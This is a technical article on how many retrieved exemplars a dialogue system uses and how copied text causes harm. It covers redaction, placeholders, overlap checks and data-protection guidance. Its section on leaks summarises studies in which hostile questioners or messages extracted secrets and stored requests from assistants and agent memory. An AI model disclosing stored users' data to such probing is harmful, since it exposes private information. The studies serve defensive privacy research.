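Many developers and researchers fix k in advance. The Exemplar Encoder-Decoder and CORGE both train on five exemplars, and END generates replies from one. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (October 2026) still sets k at five because related work had used five. Five is a reasonable starting point, but its use in earlier work doesn't show that it is the best choice.

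A better rule is to start small and add exemplars only while the improvement exceeds its margin of error. In the following example, which uses invented scores, a help desk tests five values of k on the same 400 past tickets, and staff judge whether each reply would solve the problem. The instructions and the new ticket take 600 tokens, each exemplar takes 150, and a million input tokens cost $2.50.

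If $b$ tickets get a better verdict at the larger k and $w$ get a worse one, the change is $(b - w)/400$, with a 95% margin of about $1.96\sqrt{b + w}/400$. From k = 1 to k = 3, for instance, 40 tickets get a better verdict and 20 get a worse one, so the change is 5.0 points with a margin of 3.8.

| k (invented case) | Prompt tokens | Cost per 10,000 messages | Replies that would solve the problem | Change from the previous k, in points |
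|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | $15.00 | 52% | – |
| 1 | 750 | $18.75 | 61% | +9.0 ± 4.5 |
| 3 | 1,050 | $26.25 | 66% | +5.0 ± 3.8 |
| 5 | 1,350 | $33.75 | 67% | +1.0 ± 3.1 |
| 10 | 2,100 | $52.50 | 65% | −2.0 ± 3.3 |

The rule gives k = 3. Although k = 5 has the highest score, its lead over k = 3 is well within the margin. Testing larger values was still worthwhile because scores can dip before they rise, as GPT-3.5's did.

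Each exemplar beyond three brings in more text from somebody else's conversation, with no demonstrated benefit. That is a better reason to stop at three here than cost. Two more exemplars add $7.50 per 10,000 messages, and they would solve another 100 problems if the one-point gain were real. Confirming a gain that small would take roughly 8,000 tickets, assuming the verdict changes on a tenth of them. Cost does matter when the exemplars are full support cases, because two more would add about $138 per 10,000 messages at the RAFT test's average of 2,767 tokens each.

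With a fixed k, the system retrieves the same number of exemplars for every message, although one message may have ten close matches in the store and the next may have none. A similarity threshold lets k vary, because the system keeps only the exemplars that score above the threshold, up to some maximum. Here is the same help desk with a threshold of 0.75 and a maximum of five, again with invented scores.

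| New message (invented) | Similarity of the top five | Exemplars kept | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| what is a dm | 0.91, 0.88, 0.79, 0.62, 0.57 | 3 | 1,050 |
| lightdm forgets which desktop I chose | 0.84, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61, 0.60 | 1 | 750 |
| my screen flickers when I plug in a guitar | 0.52, 0.49, 0.47, 0.47, 0.45 | 0 | 600 |

The three prompts average 800 tokens, compared with 1,050 when k is fixed at three, and the guitar player's reply doesn't include details from an unrelated fault. The best evidence for this approach in dialogue comes from Wang and colleagues' filter, which raised T5's BLEU by 0.6 with up to eight exemplars, whereas doubling k from four to eight raised it by 0.2.

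The developer has to tune the threshold on validation conversations, as with k, and retune it after any change of retriever, because a score of 0.75 from one encoder doesn't mean the same as 0.75 from another. Setting a threshold is especially awkward with raw BM25 scores because they add up over the words in the query, so a mediocre match for a long message can pass a threshold that a mediocre match for a short one would fail.

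More elaborate methods use a language model to help choose k. In *Precedent-Informed Reasoning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found no single best number of worked examples across three models and three sets of maths, science and programming problems. Their system adds examples one at a time, measures the perplexity of the whole prompt, and keeps the number that lowers it most. This requires access to the model's word probabilities, and it could favour near-copies because repeated text is easy to predict. The system then adjusts the model's weights for each question, so its good final results don't show how much choosing k this way helps.

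In *You Only Edit Once* (2026), a model reviews the selected examples and may keep the set, replace the weakest one, or delete one that is irrelevant, redundant, misleading or too long. For dialogue, this has an advantage over a threshold, which filters examples only by how well the texts match. In the Ubuntu-version example, the match was excellent, but the version number belonged to another user, which a model that reads the exemplar might notice.

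## Harm from copied text and how to prevent it

When a chatbot copies a stranger's Ubuntu version number into its reply, the user loses a few minutes. The same kind of copying could lead a clinic's chatbot to give a patient another person's diagnosis, or a shop's chatbot to promise a price the shop had agreed with a different customer. The copied sentence was true when somebody wrote it and reads naturally, so the user has little reason to doubt it.

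### Kinds of harm and the traces they leave

To find such faults afterwards, a developer needs a log that records the context, the exemplars with their dates, and the reply together. In each of the invented help-desk cases below, the reply repeats a sentence from an exemplar.

| Kind of harm | Sentence the reply repeats | Why it is wrong now | Clue in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail of the earlier case | You're on 10.04, so install php5. | This user never gave a version | "10.04" is in the exemplar but not in the context |
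| Outdated answer | On KDE, the login screen is kdm. | KDE has since replaced kdm with SDDM | Only the exemplar's date |
| Another speaker's identity | I had that crash on my laptop too. | The assistant has no laptop | A first-person claim that matches the exemplar |
| Name or contact detail | Call Tomas on extension 4417. | Tomas didn't agree to take this user's calls | A name and number that only the exemplar contains |
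| Past agent's mistake | Delete the whole settings folder. | This also deletes the user's saved passwords | One exemplar behind several replies, and users who come back |
| Past agent's rudeness | Try reading the manual first. | It was rude the first time too | Users who leave straight after the reply |

A program can find copied version numbers, names and phone numbers by looking for details that occur in the reply and an exemplar but not in the context. Other harmful copied text is harder to find. The sentence about kdm, for example, answers the question and contains nothing private. The retriever can return a past agent's single mistake for every similar question, and the mistake may come to light only after several users have followed it.

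The log is also a second copy of everyone's data. In *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval-augmented generation, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) warn that stored replies can resurface in later queries or reach people who shouldn't see them.

### Masking the words that don't fit

One remedy is to remove unsuitable words from the exemplar before the generator reads it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2018) built such a system in *Skeleton-to-Response*, using 20 million exchanges from Douban, a Chinese social network. In one of their examples, a user suggested going cycling in Dali. The retriever found an older message about cycling together, and the reply to it was "ok add my wechat", followed by an account name on WeChat, a messaging service. The retrieval-only system sent that reply, including the account name. The masking system removed the name and wrote "Add my wechat,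 I am in Dali, too".

The system first compares the new message with the old one. It collects the words that occur only in the new message and those that occur only in the old one, and turns both sets into a vector $z$. For each word of the old reply, a network combines $z$ with a vector $h_i$ for that word in its sentence, and estimates the probability of keeping it:

$$P(\text{keep word } i) = \sigma(W[h_i; z] + b)$$

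Here $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The system replaces the rejected words with blanks to make the skeleton. If the new message asks about bananas and the old one asked about apples, the skeleton of "Yes, apple is my favorite" should have a blank in place of "apple". A second network then writes the reply from the new message and the skeleton.

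Nobody had marked which words to keep, so the researchers made labels automatically. They labeled words as worth keeping if they weren't very common and also appeared, in the same order, in the reply a person really gave. A stranger's account name will hardly ever appear in that reply, so the network learns to drop such names even though the labels have nothing to do with privacy.

Measured against these labels, the better of two versions of the filter kept 86% of the words worth keeping, but half the words it kept should have been removed. The one-to-many problem makes these labels harsh, but a filter this loose still can't be the only protection for private data. It also didn't remove the cycling reply's false claims that the chatbot has a WeChat account and is in Dali.

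Three annotators rated replies to 300 messages from 1 to 5. The masking system averaged 2.75, a similar generator that read the whole retrieved reply averaged 2.58, and reranked retrieval averaged 2.52. Both differences are statistically significant. The researchers also measured edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the retrieved reply into the generated one. Masking made replies differ more from the retrieved ones. The changes were larger when the old and new messages had less in common, which is when copying does the most damage. The researchers did not count how many private details from the retrieved replies appeared in the generated ones.

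Cai and colleagues also tested two ways of using several exemplars. Writing a separate reply from each one and sending the most probable reply gave the 2.75 rating. When the generator read all the skeletons at once, the rating fell to 1.98, below even plain retrieval at 2.09. Both versions start from the same retrieved set, so the comparison doesn't test how many exemplars to retrieve, but it is a rare case in dialogue where people judged the effect of giving a generator several exemplars at once. The researchers attribute the drop to the variety of the retrieved replies. Another possible cause is that the network had trained with only one retrieved reply at a time. A current language model should handle several exemplars far better than this 2018 network did.

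### Passing on the meaning without the words

In *Controlling Dialogue Generation with Semantic Exemplars*, Gupta, Bigham and colleagues (2020) went further and removed all the words that carry content. Their system, EDGE, converts the exemplar into semantic frames, which are labels for general kinds of event, thing or relation. For example, "Eggs are very beneficial for your body" becomes FOOD, USEFULNESS, BODY-PARTS. When someone said they had started eating vegan food, a generator given the exemplar's words might have recommended eggs. EDGE used the labels to write "Vegan food can be good for your health."

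The frames come from FrameNet, a catalogue of more than 1,200 frames. In training, the generator, GPT-2, receives the frames of the reference reply, with some randomly removed, swapped or added so that it learns to tolerate errors. In use, it receives the frames of the top retrieved reply (k = 1).

Crowd workers rated replies for 100 everyday conversations from 1 to 3.

| System | Coherent | Consistent | Interesting | Keeps the exemplar's meaning |
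|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without an exemplar | 2.42 | 2.41 | 2.18 | – |
| GPT-2 with words from the exemplar | 2.19 | 2.29 | 2.11 | 2.04 |
| EDGE | 2.52 | 2.56 | 2.39 | 2.24 |
| Retrieval alone | 2.41 | 2.48 | 2.32 | – |
| Replies by people | 2.76 | 2.78 | 2.44 | – |

EDGE did significantly better than the version with words on every measure in the table. Its lead over the generator without an exemplar is significant for consistency and interest but not for coherence, and its lead over plain retrieval could be chance. The version with words did worse than the generator without an exemplar, which suggests that it was copying words that didn't fit.

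EDGE's replies contained 65% of the exemplar's frames, against 35% for an older recurrent network that takes the exemplar's words as input. EDGE's replies also overlapped slightly less with the exemplar's wording (BLEU-2 of 0.19 against 0.22). The older network sometimes copied an identity from the exemplar, and in one case it wrongly presented an audience member as a performer. Someone asked whether a concert had been good, the exemplar mentioned a folk singer, a violinist and a pianist, and the network replied "i've got a singer, but i was the violinist".

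Frames preserve a reply's purpose. In a second test, Gupta and colleagues used 20 handwritten exemplars, each with a purpose such as showing scepticism or asking for a meeting place, to answer 100 scam emails. EDGE's replies matched the intended purpose 80% of the time, compared with 33% for the generator without exemplars.

But frames lose the facts. "E.g. gdm, kdm, xdm" is useful only for its three names, which no frame can pass on. The generator has to fill the gaps itself, and it can fill them wrongly. One exemplar said the speaker was going to the store, and EDGE wrote that the speaker was going to the bank. The program that detects frames also makes mistakes. On conversational sentences, its F1 was 72% for finding the words that have a frame and 75% for naming the frame. This abstraction therefore suits conversations that depend on tone and strategy, such as counselling, much better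 than technical support. Language models can now abstract more selectively. At Purdue, for example, one rewrote old replies as instructions and kept the technical content.

### How much leaks from stores of conversations

Recent measurements mostly concern personal assistants and AI agents, not help desks. In *PrivacyBench*, Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025) simulated four communities with 48 members in all and gave the members chats, purchase histories and secrets, such as a planned surprise party. Each assistant spoke on behalf of one member and searched that member's documents. Another model then chatted with the assistant for up to ten rounds and tried to learn a secret.

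Across five models, the assistants told a secret to someone who shouldn't know it in an average of 15.8% of conversations. An instruction to protect secrets cut this to 5.1%, but when the questions were direct, one model, Kimi-K2, leaked more with the instruction (18.1%) than without it (14.6%). The search returned a document containing a secret in about 62% of turns with or without the instruction.

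The test counts only complete disclosures, so it misses hints. However, the questioner was trying to uncover information, unlike most users. Subtle conversation on related subjects led to leaks almost as often as direct questions (15.3% against 16.3%), so a user could probably cause a leak by accident.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) covers a case closer to exemplar use, with two agents that reuse past users' requests as examples. Thirty hostile messages extracted 50 of the 200 requests stored by a medical-records agent and 26 of the 200 stored by a shopping agent. The medical-records agent retrieved only four past requests at a time, and the shopping agent three. A reply can't reveal an exemplar that the retriever didn't return, so a small k limits how much a single reply can leak, but an attacker can still extract more by sending more messages.

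### What data protection authorities say

The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, published *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* in 2025. The guidance covers any reference documents that a language model can search, which would include a store of customer conversations. The authorities write that incomplete or outdated documents lead to wrong output, so the organisation in charge has to check its documents regularly. It must also remove or anonymise any personal data the system doesn't need.

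The authorities also see an advantage in retrieval. An organisation can correct or delete a document in the store, while information a model learned in training is much harder to remove. People have a legal right to correction and deletion.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also restricts the reuse itself. An organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Customers write to a help desk to get their own problems solved, so before using their messages to answer strangers, the organisation has to show that this use is compatible with the original purpose or find another basis, such as consent.

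*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (EDPB Support Pool of Experts, 2025) recommends measures such as access control and masking or anonymising personal data. Contractors wrote it for the European Data Protection Board, and it doesn't necessarily reflect the Board's official position. The document's method for rating risks puts psychological profiles in the most sensitive class of data, which alone gives a leak the highest severity. A risk with that severity counts as "very high" even when it is unlikely. A leak from a store of real counselling conversations would probably get this rating, unlike a leak from an archive of printer faults.

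### Consent and access limits

The first safeguard is to decide whose conversations enter the store and who may search them. This excludes conversations from people who have refused, and whole classes of ticket, such as complaints about a colleague. A rule can also block some questions before the search runs. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes an assistant for support staff at a Romanian government agency, with a store of 15,073 past tickets. If someone asks for a named beneficiary's tax code, the assistant gives a fixed reply that it has no access to live data. This prevents it from presenting a code from an old ticket as current.

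Access limits are less useful for a help desk than for a personal assistant. A personal assistant can check whether the person asking may see a document, but a help desk reuses one customer's fix for another, so nearly every useful ticket comes from another customer. Access limits also leave everything in the permitted tickets exposed, and they shrink the store, which leaves fewer close matches for unusual problems. Access control also needs more development. Bodea and colleagues rate privacy measures relative to one another on scales from 0 to 1, and they give access control 0.65 for relevance but only 0.17 for maturity.

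### Redaction before indexing

Redaction removes names, addresses and account numbers before a conversation enters the store. Patterns catch details with a fixed form, such as tax codes, and lists or trained models catch names. Larger models aren't always better at this. *RedactionBench* (2026) found that small language models fine-tuned for redaction did worse than still smaller models that only tag words.

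Mușetoiu describes a case in which redaction missed people's full names. One pass made 64,701 replacements across 81% of the tickets, and a check found no remaining details of the kinds it was looking for. The assistant then gave a technician's full name in reply to a test question. The redaction had covered usernames but not full names in ordinary sentences and email signatures, so another pass removed 523 full names.

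Redaction can also remove too much. The program misidentified two common Romanian words as usernames and masked them everywhere for eleven days, damaging about 3,000 indexed passages. Mușetoiu now assumes that any candidate name appearing in more than 1,000 tickets is an ordinary word and ignores it.

Secrets that don't include names are harder to filter out. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give the example of a planned resignation, which contains nothing that a pattern could match. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in commercial AI agents, likewise found that filtering identifiers is not enough, because the agents had stored many other sensitive details. Questions about specific attributes also recovered around 20% more stored information than users could see in their own view of the memory, and users can't ask a company to delete information they don't know it has.

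Retrieving more tickets makes it more likely that the generator will see a name the redactor missed. Suppose a redactor finds 99% of names and each ticket contains three. About 3% of tickets will still contain a name. If these tickets are as likely to be retrieved as any others, the chance that at least one exemplar contains a name is 3% at k = 1, 14% at k = 5 and 26% at k = 10. The share of replies containing one will be lower, because the generator won't copy the name every time.

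### Placeholders for case details

A placeholder such as "<version>" shows the generator what kind of detail belongs in a sentence, whereas deleting the detail leaves a gap. In Mușetoiu's system, placeholders protected people and also improved the drafts. The assistant writes database corrections for a technician to run, and it used to insert an earlier beneficiary's real numbers. Once the exemplars had placeholders, it left a blank for the technician to fill. It then passed 23 of 27 automatic checks, up from 20. That is a gain of only three checks, and a language model's output varies between runs, but all the new passes were on drafts of this kind, so the placeholders are a credible explanation.

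Numbered placeholders also distinguish the people in a conversation. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a design that replaces names with labels such as [PERSON_1] before the text reaches the model, so the model's provider and the logs receive only labels. The service can then restore the real values in the output. With exemplars, it should restore only the current customer's values. If the exemplar and the new conversation both contain a [PERSON_1], the service could put the customer's name where the exemplar had a technician's. Using different labels for the two sources prevents this.

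Placeholders miss details expressed in ordinary words, such as "now that you've moved back in with your parents". Unfilled placeholders can also appear in the reply, as happened in Jeršek and colleagues' ticket system. Masking can also hide the detail that made the old fix work. If a command applies only to Ubuntu 10.04, the generator must be given that fact, so the developer should keep the version as a condition on the exemplar and mask it only where it describes the earlier user.

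### Expiry dates

An expiry date removes old entries whether or not anyone has noticed a fault in them, and it limits how long the organisation holds personal data. It is the only automatic safeguard here aimed at outdated answers, but it won't remove an answer that has just become wrong, such as a price that changed overnight.

A short limit also deletes good answers to rare problems. If a fault turns up once every two years on average, a store that keeps twelve months of tickets will contain an example only about 39% of the time. A more precise method is to link each entry to the product version or manual page it depends on, and review the entry when that version or page changes. This takes more work because somebody has to record the links.

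### An overlap check on the reply

Before sending a reply, a program can compare it with the exemplars. The simplest check looks for long runs of identical words. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025) measures leakage this way, by counting the test prompts whose replies repeat text from the store word for word. Such a check misses a paraphrased secret or a single copied number in an otherwise new sentence.

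A check on individual details catches the number, but it needs a rule for which details are harmless. Suppose a reply contains "gdm", "10.04" and a username, all from the exemplar and not in the context. A rule that blocks rare words would correctly block the username, which occurs in two stored conversations, and allow "gdm", which occurs in hundreds. But it would also allow "10.04", because thousands of users had that version. Versions, prices and dates therefore need a stricter rule. Any that the reply states as facts about this user or case must come from the context or a live database.

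The check takes almost no resources to run, and its main drawback is false alarms, which delay good replies. The check works best on a redacted store. Mușetoiu tests every new version of the assistant for full names from the redaction list. The store should no longer contain these names, so any that appear in an answer indicate a fault, and the new version can't go into use. The same test could run on every live reply.

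### Human review

A person can recognise bad advice, a rude tone or a secret that contains no name, while automatic checks mostly can't. In Mușetoiu's system, the assistant only writes a draft, and a technician decides whether to run it. But reviewers miss copied details that look plausible. A technician who sees "you're on 10.04" has no reason to question it unless the screen shows that the number came from another ticket. The review page should therefore highlight every detail that comes only from an exemplar.

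At 30 seconds per reply, reviewing 10,000 replies takes 83 hours. If the overlap check flags 4% of them and staff read only those, the review takes a little over three hours. The other 96% go out unread, and some may repeat a past agent's mistake, which the check can miss because bad advice often contains no suspicious detail. Staff can estimate how often this happens by reading a random sample of the unflagged replies. For medical or financial advice, it may be worth reading every reply.

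### When copying is right

The generator should copy some text exactly. A crisis line's phone number, the terms of a refund, or a command that deletes files can do harm if the generator changes a word or digit.

Mușetoiu first had a language model read groups of similar tickets containing database scripts and write a standard guide for each group. Of the 41 guides, 23 contained destructive commands, such as deletions, that were in none of the original tickets. In the second version, the program copies the script word for word from the most typical ticket in each group, with personal details masked. The model writes only the explanation around the script, and a filter removes any commands the model adds.

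A script copied exactly may still not fit the new case. One request needed a database change that no past ticket had made. The model adapted a script written for a different operation and invented a table name. Mușetoiu then let the assistant reuse a script only to change the same field as the original. When no script qualifies, the assistant shows the nearest past tickets with a note that there is no exact match.

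A help desk can apply the same idea by marking some stored replies as approved and noting when each applies and who checked it. The overlap check should allow exact copies of approved replies and block copies that differ by a few words.
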